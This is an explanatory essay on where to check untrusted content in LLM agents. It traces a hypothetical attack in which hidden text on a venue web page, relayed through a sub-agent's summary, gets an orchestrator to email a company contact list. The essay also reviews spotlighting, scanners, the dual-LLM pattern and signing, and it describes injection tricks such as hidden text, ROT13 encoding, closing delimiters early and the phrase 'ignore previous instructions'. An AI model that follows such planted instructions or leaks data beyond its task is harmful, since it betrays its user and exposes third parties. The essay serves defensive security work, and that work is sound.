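# Checking untrusted content once at the edge or at every boundary in LLM agents

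## How outside content reaches an agent and where it can be checked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a calendar. An agent reads text from many people besides its user, and any of them can write a sentence that the model follows as if it were an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers who want to stop it have to decide whether to check for it once, when the user's message comes in, or every time text passes into something the agent relies on.

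Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model writes a request, such as "open this page". Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues until it reaches a stopping condition. The goal can come from a person or another agent. In many products, one agent, the orchestrator, delegates parts of a task to sub-agents and reads their answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, divide the loop into planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state. Outside text enters at the last step, which largely consists of adding the tool's output to the text the model will read next.

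### One stream of tokens

The context is the text the model reads on each pass through the agent's loop. According to Anthropic, it includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, external data and the message history. It grows as the loop runs.

A chat program stores this material as a list of messages, each labelled with a role: system, user, assistant or tool. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template converts these messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which a model operates, and usually inserts special tokens to mark who is speaking. Each model learns its marker convention in training. Two chat models built on Mistral-7B use different markers for the same conversation, and either would do much worse with the other's. Tool lists also pass through the template. In chat-bricks, a small templating library, the template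 that produces the final prompt string takes the tools as input, along with the names and descriptions of any skills (saved instructions for a type of task).

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the intended ranking of roles, in which system text outranks user text and the model should treat tool output as information rather than commands. They found that models infer a text's role more from how it sounds than from the tag around it.

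Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. The fix is to send the user's input separately from the command, as a parameter that the database engine cannot execute. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that LLMs have no equivalent, since a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, still described prompt injection as an unsolved architectural problem in a talk covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

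### Direct and indirect injection

The trusted context is the part of an agent's context whose instructions it is meant to follow, or that it acts on without further question. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Direct injection arrives in the user's message, and OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also counts cases where users trigger the behaviour by accident. Indirect injection sits inside content that the model reads, such as a website or a file.

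Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In a common example of the indirect form, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses this example to divide the input into a trusted prompt written by the system's designer and untrusted data from outside. This division works well for a single model call but is harder to maintain in an agent, where data from one call can appear in the next inside a message from a trusted component.

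### The channels

A channel is any route by which text reaches an agent. Common channels differ in who can write to them and when their text enters the context.

| Channel | Who can put text into it | When the text enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes | When the user sends it |
| Web page | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment | When the agent opens the page |
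| Email | Anyone who has the address | When the agent reads the mailbox |
| Chat channel | Every member, through messages and through metadata such as display names, topics and file names | When the agent loads the conversation |
| Tool result | Whoever controls the service or the record behind the tool | After each call |
| Tool description | The tool's publisher | Usually before the first user message |
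| Retrieved document | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | When a search matches it |
| Memory | The agent, copying from any other channel | Often in a later session |
| Skill file | Its author, and anyone who can edit it | Description at the start, full text on use |
| Sub-agent's answer | The sub-agent, working from whatever it read | When the sub-agent finishes |

A filter on user messages covers the first row. It can also stop some text from outsiders. Greshake and colleagues describe a trick in which a user copies a snippet from an attacker's website and pastes it into the chat, along with the injection it contains. But they also pointed out in 2023 that retrieval opened routes where some systems at the time applied no input filtering.

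Users can't be expected to notice injected instructions either. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser, followed instructions on the page that were invisible to the user. They also suggested hiding instructions in images, encoding them to get past filters, or planting a short instruction that just makes the model fetch a longer one.

### An assistant with six channels and one filter

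Suppose an office assistant has six channels: messages from its user, email, company chat, web pages, a memory store and a calendar. An orchestrator handles everything except the web and can send email. It leaves the web to a research sub-agent, which can only open pages and write summaries. The developers have installed one filter, which looks for injected instructions in the user's messages.

1. The user asks the assistant to find a venue for a team meeting in June and reserve a date. The filter runs on this request and passes it, correctly, since there is nothing wrong with it.
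2. The orchestrator delegates the search to the research sub-agent.
3. The sub-agent opens a venue's page. In white letters on a white background, the page instructs AI assistants to report that the venue holds dates only for clients who email their staff contact list to a certain address. The hidden text has now passed from the open web into an agent's context.
4. The sub-agent writes its summary: capacity, prices, and the supposed rule about the contact list. The summary passes into the context of the orchestrator, which has far wider permissions.
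5. The orchestrator takes the contact list from its memory store and calls the email tool. The model's output has passed to a component that can act on the outside world, and the list is gone.

A boundary is a point where content passes from a less trusted source into a more trusted context or a more privileged component. The attacker's instruction crossed three boundaries, at steps 3, 4 and 5. The filter was at a fourth, between the user and the orchestrator, which the instruction never crossed.

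Arthur's *Prompt Injection in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes much the same path, from a poisoned document through a sub-agent to an email containing a customer list. The scenario is an illustration, not an incident report, and Arthur sells the kind of guardrail it recommends as a defense. Still, the path relies only on components doing their ordinary jobs.

The text changes at step 4. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of Anthropic's advice to developers, a sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return only 1,000 to 2,000 to the lead agent. This is a sensible way to keep the lead agent's context short, but it also means that the lead agent never receives the page. It receives a polite sentence about booking terms, without the white lettering or the phrase addressed to AI assistants. Provenance, the record of where each statement came from, is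 also lost unless someone designed the summary to carry it. A filter that would have caught the original at step 3 might well pass the summary at step 4.

The attack can also work more slowly, through the memory store. If the orchestrator saves the venue's "rule" as a note, the note can come back weeks later in a session where nobody has opened a web page. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described attacks that persist by copying the injection into memory. Arthur adds that two agents sharing a store can pass an injection between them without exchanging a message.

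### The confused deputy

The venue's owner had no right to the contact list and no access to the company's mail. The orchestrator had both and used them on the owner's behalf, while its context indicated that it was working for its user. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them.

The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote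 the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. He considered having the compiler refuse certain file names, but found no good list because other files besides the billing file were sensitive and new ones would keep appearing. He also noted that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone granted the licence. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could not pass on a right they did not have.

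David C is less hopeful about LLMs. He calls them "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can reduce the risk and the damage but cannot remove the confusion. Hardy's compiler received the user's file name as a separate item that a better system could label. The office assistant's orchestrator, however, receives its user's request and the venue's false rule in one stream of tokens, and decides what to do based on the whole stream.

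### Once at the edge, or at every boundary

Perimeter defence means checking untrusted input once, at the outer entry point, and trusting it afterwards. The office assistant has a perimeter defence. A perimeter defence is reasonable for a chatbot without tools, documents or memory, because the user's message is its only input. Per-boundary defence means checking content at every boundary it crosses, regardless of earlier checks.

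Developers can end up checking only at the edge without deciding to. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a "guardrail" is an automatic check that can halt a run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* states that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool guardrails run only on the function tools the developer attaches them to. If the office assistant used this toolkit, an input guardrail on the orchestrator would check the request about the venue, and an output guardrail would check the closing reply to the user, which would probably confirm that the date is reserved. Neither would run on the summary or the email. OpenAI explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent because they are intended for user input, and it warns developers not to rely on agent-level guardrails alone where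 they need a check around every tool call.

A developer who does want more checks has three places to put them.

**A check can run when the harness fetches content.** The most information is available at this point, including the address, the raw page and any white-on-white text. In the example, the check would run at step 3, before the sub-agent's model read anything. But the harness fetches content in many places, so the code for email, the chat channel and the calendar would each need the check. A sub-agent's answer is not fetched, so this check would not cover it.

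**A check can run when content enters a model's context**, as the harness assembles the prompt. It can cover memory notes and sub-agent answers as well as pages. It may scan the text for instructions, or enclose it in markers meant to make the model treat it as data. In the example, it could run at steps 3 and 4, though at step 4 it could examine only the tidied summary.

**When the agent acts.** The check here examines the proposed action, regardless of what text led to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must validate before anything executes it. At step 5, a fixed rule could stop the agent from sending staff data outside the company, or the run could pause until the user approves the email, which OpenAI's toolkit supports. David C emphasises this checkpoint most. He favours limits that do not depend on an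 LLM's judgement, and cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the orchestrator would lose access to the contact list after reading a summary of a stranger's web page, which would make it much less useful for booking venues.

Checks on actions also have gaps. Fogel reported cases in which a list of approved commands made an attack easier because it already included the commands the attacker needed. Some injections also work without any action. If the hidden text had only told AI assistants to rank this venue first, the sub-agent would have passed the ranking on, the orchestrator would have repeated it, and the user would have received bad advice without any tool call that a check could have stopped.

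## What security theory says about checking once or at every crossing

The developers of the office assistant put one filter between the user and the orchestrator and trusted everything behind it. The designers of shared computers faced a similar choice in the early 1970s, and most of the rules they wrote favour checking at every crossing. Those rules apply only partly to LLM agents, because they were written for systems where a check gives an exact answer, and a check for injected instructions does not.

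### Checking every access

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly relied on a barrier around the machine and its users, and had cleared every user for the most secret material inside. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, pointed out that such a barrier is no defence against a malicious user who already has legitimate access. He and his fellow panel members proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the first program may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

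Under the second condition, Anderson wrote, if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards as the monitor. His example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Programs used the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. The operating system was therefore part of the security apparatus, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to verify.

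The office assistant's email connector is in a similar position. It passes messages to the orchestrator unfiltered, so the language model between a stranger's email and the company's contact list becomes part of the security apparatus. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the related idea of a trusted computing base, the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. In it they include the software that isolates tools and the store of login secrets, but not user input, outside content or tool output.

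Complete mediation, a design principle from 1975, generalises the second condition. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation. The system also needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

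Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a system grants access only with explicit permission. A designer's mistake then usually causes a refusal, and someone soon complains. If a system instead allows whatever no rule forbids, a mistake lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. The office assistant works this second way. If its developers connect a seventh channel and do nothing else, text from that channel goes straight into the orchestrator's context and everything appears to work.

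Company networks later had the same problem as the Air Force. A firewall kept outsiders out, but an attacker who got past it could move freely from machine to machine. In 2020 NIST, the US standards agency, published *Zero Trust Architecture*, which describes the alternative. Under zero trust, a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the network, and permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. NIST compares a perimeter to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. It calls such an area an implicit trust zone and recommends keeping it as small as possible, because a checkpoint cannot apply rules to traffic that has already passed it. In the office assistant, the implicit trust zone contains the sub-agent, the memory store, the email tool and the contact list.

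However, all these rules concern authority, and the orchestrator in the venue attack was a confused deputy that had every permission it used. A reference monitor at step 5 would therefore have let the email through. A zero-trust system would have correctly confirmed that the summary came from the genuine research sub-agent. Anderson came closer to the problem in remarking that networked computers accepted messages from each other on the questionable assumption that the sender was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one computer might compromise the whole network. The venue's owner dictated one sentence of the sub-agent's summary without controlling the sub-agent. The principles specify where checks belong, but not what a check on text should test for.

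### Checks along the way and checks at the end

A rule from network design seems at first to favor a single check at the end. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk can misread data, the software can copy a block wrongly, the network can lose a packet, and either machine can crash. The designers could reinforce every step, or they could have B read the finished copy back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number that almost always changes if the data changes) and send it to A, which compares it with the original's checksum. Only this last check covers all the threats, and the program needs it however reliable the network is. Checks along the way reduce the number of retries, which can make copying much faster, but they do not establish that the final copy is correct.

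Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at MIT where the final check was missing. Several local networks exchanged data through gateways that verified a checksum on each hop, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. Then one gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data between buffers, after one check and before the next. The errors corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

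That network had a check at every boundary but none on what happened inside a gateway. An agent has the same gap. In the venue attack, the sub-agent rewrote the page as a summary between the crossings at steps 3 and 4. Filters at both crossings would have examined the page and the summary, but neither would have compared the two.

Saltzer and colleagues add that a designer has to pick the right end points. A listener on a live telephone call can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so the network may drop a little sound. The listener to a recorded message can't, and accuracy along the way matters more. For an agent, the plausible end points are what the user meant and what the agent did. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define security in these terms. They compare an agent to a compiler, which has to preserve the meaning of a program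 while translating it, and arrive at four conditions:

- every action traces back to an instruction from the user;
- sensitive data does not flow to unauthorised destinations;
- outside text does not distort the agent's judgement;
- each tool does only what it declares.

They rated eleven existing defences, found none that met all four, and argue that stacking more mechanisms will not close the gaps. The ratings are their own judgements, but the list of four is useful because it shows what a check at the end would have to establish.

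An agent, however, has no equivalent of the checksum that computer B compares with A's, because nobody can compute whether an email with a contact list attached is what the user meant by asking for a venue in June. The closest substitutes are fixed rules on actions and a person who approves them, and approving actions uses up that person's attention. Earlier checks therefore have roughly the role that Saltzer and colleagues gave them. A filter that removes most injections before the orchestrator reads them need not be perfect if it keeps alarming requests for approval rare enough for the user to read each one.

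### How PHP's magic quotes failed

The nearest precedent for treating content at the edge comes from web programming. In SQL, the database query language, a text value is enclosed in single quotation marks, so an apostrophe in the text can end the value early and turn what follows into a command. Escaping prevents this by putting a backslash before the apostrophe, so that the database reads it as an ordinary character.

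PHP, a language for building websites, did this automatically. Its "magic quotes" feature, on by default, put a backslash before every quotation mark, backslash and null character that arrived in a web address, form or cookie. This happened before any of the programmer's own code ran. According to the PHP manual, the feature was meant to help keep beginners' code from being dangerous.

In PHP Architect's *Magic Quotes* (2005), a columnist argued that programmers should escape text on its way out, because the right form depends on the destination. An apostrophe needs a backslash on its way to a MySQL database, while a web page needs `&lt;` in place of `<`. When text arrived, PHP had no information about its destination, so it escaped everything for a database. Text that went into an email therefore reached its reader with stray backslashes. The columnist also thought the escaping was too crude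 to protect any destination.

One complaint is that magic quotes hide missing escaping by preventing the errors that would reveal it. Without them, a customer called O'Brien soon causes a database error, and the programmer discovers that a query lacks escaping. The columnist concluded that the feature made applications less secure overall, but offered no measurements. PHP's developers deprecated magic quotes in version 5.3 and removed them in 5.4.

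Stored data was another weakness. In the attack that programmers call second-order SQL injection, the harmful text passes the edge safely and does its damage on the way back:

1. An attacker registers on a website under the name `admin'#`.
2. Magic quotes add a backslash, so the query that creates the account is safe. The database uses the backslash to read the apostrophe correctly and then discards it. The stored name is again `admin'#`.
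3. The attacker asks to change the account's password. The website looks up the name in its own database and builds a new query from it, which sets the password where the name is `'admin'#'`.
4. The apostrophe ends the name after "admin", and MySQL ignores everything after the hash sign as a comment. The database changes the administrator's password.

Magic quotes worked at step 2, but the text came back by a route they did not cover, and the programmer trusted it because it came from the site's own database. PHP had a separate setting that escaped text read from databases and files, but it relied on the same guess about where the text would be used. The office assistant's memory store can lead to the same mistake, because a saved note looks like the company's own data no matter who first wrote the text in it.

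The lasting fix, which took a long time to arrive, was to prepare text at the point of use, where the programmer knows its destination. David C places the first descriptions of SQL injection in the 1990s and the peak of attacks around 2010, and says a decade of compromises and data leaks led to better defaults. He warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

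### English has no escaping function

The SQL precedent supports a check at the point of use, but the SQL fix does not transfer to LLM agents. An escaping function *e* guarantees that, for any text *s*, the database reads *e*(*s*), between quotation marks, as the value *s* and nothing else. This guarantee follows from the grammar of SQL, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A programmer who escapes correctly at the point of use needs no second check, and escaping twice would corrupt the data.

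No such function exists for text that a language model reads. David C says that enclosing a web page in markers can make injection harder but is not guaranteed to prevent it. He advises particular caution with filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

The third condition of Qu and colleagues, on judgement, gives an idea of how much an exact guarantee would have to cover. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the outside text, *J* the agent's decision, and *δ* any addition to *d* that leaves the correct answer unchanged. They require, for every such *δ*:

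*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

If *d* is a set of venue pages and *δ* is a line calling one venue the experts' favourite, the agent must rank the venues exactly as it would without that line. Qu and colleagues find that even CaMeL does not meet this condition. CaMeL is a defence that derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and they judge that it provably meets the conditions on instructions and data flow.

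In practice, a check on natural language is a detector with an error rate. Unlike with SQL, where one correct operation in the right place is enough, the number of checks in an agent matters, as do how much their errors overlap and how often they block harmless text.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose the office assistant's filter misses 10% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. These are round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, and an attacker who rewrites a text until it passes will succeed more than 10% of the time.

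An attacker doesn't choose a channel at random. If *m* is the share of injections that gets through a given channel, the attacker's chance is the largest *m* among the channels they can write to. The average over channels can improve a good deal while that maximum stays where it was:

| Channels with the filter | Average share missed | Share missed on the weakest channel |
|---|---|---|
| User messages only | 85% | 100% |
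| All except the calendar | 25% | 100% |
| All six | 10% | 10% |

Extending the filter from one channel to five cuts the average from 85% to 25%, but makes no difference to an attacker who can send a calendar invitation. A stranger who cannot post in the company chat gains nothing directly from a gap there. Developers who can't cover every channel at once should therefore start with those open to anyone, such as email and the web. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If the filter's errors are independent, ten differently worded emails have a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

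Several checks in a row can do much better than one. If three checks each miss 10% and their misses are independent, an injection passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But the same detector run three times on the same text still misses about 10%, because a text that passes the first time will pass again. For any two checks,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

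The second factor can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Two detectors trained on similar collections of attacks probably miss many of the same ones. If the second misses half of what got past the first, the pair misses 5% of attacks, five times the 1% they would miss if their errors were independent.

False alarms also add up. A research task could easily involve 50 crossings, counting pages, tool results, memory notes and summaries. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, compared with 1% for a single filter on one user message. To keep the overall chance at 1% across 50 crossings, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

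The rarity of real attacks makes this worse. If one text in 10,000 contains an injection, for every 10,000 texts the filter catches 0.9 injections on average and raises about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A user who has to dismiss so many false alarms will probably stop reading the alarms, and a harness that silently drops every flagged text will lose many harmless ones.

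### When a second check adds something

It follows from the formula that a second check is worth its false alarms only if it can catch something the first one missed. The same detector, applied to the same text for the same reader, catches nothing new. Something has to differ between the two occasions:

- **The text skipped the first check.** This is the calendar invitation in the table. The "second" check is really the only one, and it brings the attacker's best channel down from 100%.
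- Something changed the text after the check. A sub-agent summarised it, a tool decoded it, or the harness placed two harmless fragments side by side so that together they read as an instruction. The new version may be easier or harder to detect than the old one, but a verdict on the old one doesn't settle the matter.
- The text went into storage and came back, as in second-order SQL injection. By then the developers may have improved the detector, or withdrawn their trust from the source.
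- The next reader has more authority. A sentence that can do little through an agent that only opens pages may be dangerous in front of one that can send email, and a stricter threshold makes sense there.

Step 4 of the venue attack meets two of these conditions, since the sub-agent had rewritten the page and the orchestrator had more authority. Developers can skip the check when none of the conditions applies. For example, the model rereads the same venue page on every pass through the loop, and scanning it each time would cost money and find nothing new. The harness can reuse the earlier verdict if it stores it with the exact text, the reader and the detector version, and discards it when any of these changes. This follows the warning about remembered results in the principle of complete mediation.

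### One check in the right place

A perimeter still has considerable advantages. One filter on user messages runs exactly once per message, because those messages arrive by a single path. An auditor has only one piece of code and one log to inspect. Six filters in six connectors, perhaps written by six programmers, are harder to keep consistent. By Anderson's conditions they may well be worse, because there is more code to test and there are more ways for the system to fail to invoke a filter. NIST observes that US agencies used to enforce security policy at large choke points because these gave the most effect for the effort. It expects most organisations to keep using a mixture of perimeter and zero trust.

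A choke point is a single piece of code through which all content has to pass. The office assistant's developers put theirs in a poor place, since only one of six channels runs through it. A much better place is where the harness assembles the context, because an email, a web page, a memory note or a sub-agent's answer cannot influence a model until it becomes part of the text the model reads. One check there covers all six channels and the summaries, and there is still only one piece of code to audit. The check also covers any channel added later, with no work from whoever connects it, provided integrations have no other way to write to the context.

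This combines the coverage of per-boundary defence with the simplicity of a perimeter, but it can lose details that were available when the harness fetched the content, such as a page's address. Saltzer and colleagues noted the same problem with shared lower layers, which often perform a function less well because they have less information than the application. The code that fetches a page can pass along a record of where it came from, but that record is useful only if it survives summaries and storage. For sensitive data, Qu and colleagues require such marks to persist from one session to the next.

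A shared check also creates shared failures. A wording that gets past the detector on one channel will probably get past it on all of them, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that no single safeguard is reliable against worst-case input. The check itself can also go down. SecurityWeek's coverage of the zero-trust document quotes a comparison with the Amazon S3 outage of February 2017: if the component that enforces policy becomes unreachable, a whole enterprise can stop working. An office assistant with fail-safe defaults would stop reading its mail until the check came back, while one without them would read everything unchecked.

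Finally, a check on the context does not cover what the agent does next, so the email at step 5 still needs a separate check. It also does not cover what happens inside tools. Qu and colleagues give the example of a third-party image-generation skill whose hidden code reads the user's SSH key, a login credential, and sends it to a remote server. The attacker's instructions are in that code, so the model never has to read them.

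## How checks at a boundary work

At step 4 of the venue attack, the orchestrator receives the research sub-agent's summary, which contains the capacity and prices it needs along with the false rule about the contact list. A check at this boundary has to keep the rule from doing harm while letting the capacity and prices through.

Developers can mark the summary, scan it, reduce it to a few fixed fields, sign it, or label it with its origin. They can also let it through and check what the orchestrator does next. These methods provide very different guarantees, and the stricter ones tend to limit what the agent can do.

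### Marking the text as data

Wrapping is the simplest method. The harness encloses the summary in markers, and the system prompt tells the orchestrator's model to treat everything between them as data. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, wraps outside content in this way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested wrapping at Microsoft along with two stronger kinds of marking:

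- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that "seats 60 guests" becomes "seats^60^guests".
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword, and gave them to three OpenAI models. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Adding delimiters cut the rate roughly in half, from about 60%. Datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for stronger models.

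They advise against plain delimiters. An attacker who learns the symbols can close the block early and write the rest of the attack outside it, much as an apostrophe ends a text value in SQL. They recommend drawing a new random marker for every call. A marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* can take *N*ᵏ values, so five characters from a set of 30 leave an attacker one chance in 24.3 million of guessing it. Marks placed only between words would miss an attack written without spaces. Some encodings are also unsafe. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker can therefore write the injection in ROT13, and the defender's own encoding will turn it back into English.

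Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, propose tags that also name the source. The harness puts the user's commands in one kind of tag and tool responses in another, and standing instructions tell the model not to follow instructions from tools or other agents by default. The contributors, from AWS, Cisco, Google and other companies, want the proposal to become an industry standard, but they report no experiments. They concede that models will differ in how well they follow such instructions, and that small models may not reason well enough to follow them reliably.

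The harness can guarantee that the marks are there and that an outsider could not have guessed them, but it can't guarantee how the model will treat marked text. Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why marking works. Google's researchers offer a partial explanation in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body, and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model. They expected it to work poorly against attacks in some other languages.

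If that explanation is right, marking should work best against attacks with recognisable trigger phrases. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, at least shows that the benefit varies widely. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 0.16% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted injections. On ASB-OPI, where the attacker's tools are mixed in with the legitimate ones, the rate fell only from 59.8% to 51.1%.

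Marking probably does little against the venue's rule. The marks are meant to stop the orchestrator from following instructions in the summary, but the summary only states how the venue takes bookings, which is what the orchestrator asked the sub-agent to find out.

### Scanning it before the model reads it

A scanner is a separate model that reads the text first and returns a verdict or a score. It has the error rates and overlapping misses described earlier, so its result for any particular text may be wrong. The burden it adds depends largely on what the harness does with flagged text.

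Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a "prompt-injection probe" to scan files, web pages, command output and other tool results before they enter the agent's context, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. The agent still gets the text, so a false alarm does very little harm, but a correct alarm helps only if the model follows the warning.

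Dropping flagged text is safer, but the agent completes far fewer tasks. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) tested PIGuard, a classifier for injected text, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. On AgentDojo, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate from 46.7% to 1.2%, but the agent completed only 18.8% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 61.3% without any defence. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks where outside content often includes harmless instructions that the agent needs, PIGuard cut completion from 53.3% to 10.0% even without an attack.

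Venue pages contain many harmless instructions, such as to pay a deposit within seven days, send final numbers a week ahead, or ring the office about parking. A scanner strict enough to flag the rule about the contact list might well flag the deposit instruction too, while a more lenient one would let both through.

### Letting only fixed fields through

A stricter approach is to keep outside text away from the powerful model altogether. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted input. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes material between them. In the office assistant this would work as follows:

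1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks the controller to fetch the venue's page.
2. The controller stores the page under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the page to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user. It has never read either text.

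Willison lets the privileged model read the quarantined model's answer only when code can verify it, such as when the answer is a choice from a fixed list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses constrained decoding for this, which prevents a model from producing anything outside a given format. The format for a venue might have a whole number for capacity, a number for the price, and yes or no for whether the date is free. The rule about the contact list fits none of these fields, so it cannot reach the privileged model.

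This guarantee is exact, like escaping in SQL, and does not depend on recognising an attack. The narrowest version is a design called map-reduce. In Willison's example, each sub-agent reads one file and answers only whether the file is relevant. A hijacked sub-agent can give the wrong answer but cannot send an instruction.

The values can still be false. The page could make the quarantined model report a price of £1, which would put the venue at the top of the list. The attacker can also choose a value that the privileged model uses without seeing it, such as the recipient address for an email. A free-text field for "other conditions" would let the whole rule through again. Without such a field, the orchestrator also misses real conditions, and may lose the booking because it never learned about the deposit.

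Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the tools return. Fetching a page and showing the user a summary is data-independent, but carrying out today's items from a to-do list isn't, because the right calls depend on the items. A privileged model that handles only variable names can solve only data-independent tasks. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", largely because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single feature that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the protection.

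### Signing the message

A signature addresses a different problem, which is whether the summary really came from the research sub-agent. A2AS compares its "authenticated prompts" to HMAC, a common way for programs to sign requests to each other. In an HMAC scheme, both sides hold a secret key *k*, and the sender's harness computes a short tag:

*t* = HMAC(*k*, sender ‖ recipient ‖ message)

The sign ‖ means the items are joined end to end. The orchestrator's harness recomputes the tag *t* from what it received and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Someone without the key cannot produce a matching tag for an altered summary or for a new one written in the sub-agent's name.

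A2AS computes a hash from a prompt's origin, content and metadata and puts it in the tag around the text. Developers can reject a prompt whose hash is wrong and log the request for investigators. Valid hashes provide a record of, for example, which email led to which database query. Signing also helps against forged tags and edited notes in the memory store, provided the attacker cannot get the harness to sign the new text.

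None of this stops the venue attack, because the genuine sub-agent wrote the summary and its signature is valid. A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't show that the content is harmless. Signatures could make things worse if the developers let the orchestrator act on signed messages without further checks.

A signed message would be more useful if it also listed the pages used to write the summary. The harness has to record each page's origin and attach it to everything derived from that page. If the sub-agent's model wrote the list instead, hidden text in a page could make it name a more reputable source.

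### Labels that travel with the text

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, does this. The system attaches a label to each piece of data and calculates the label of anything made from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels for agents. For integrity there are two, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U, which means that U is the more restrictive. When several inputs go into one output, the output gets their join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers them all:

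label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input *n*)

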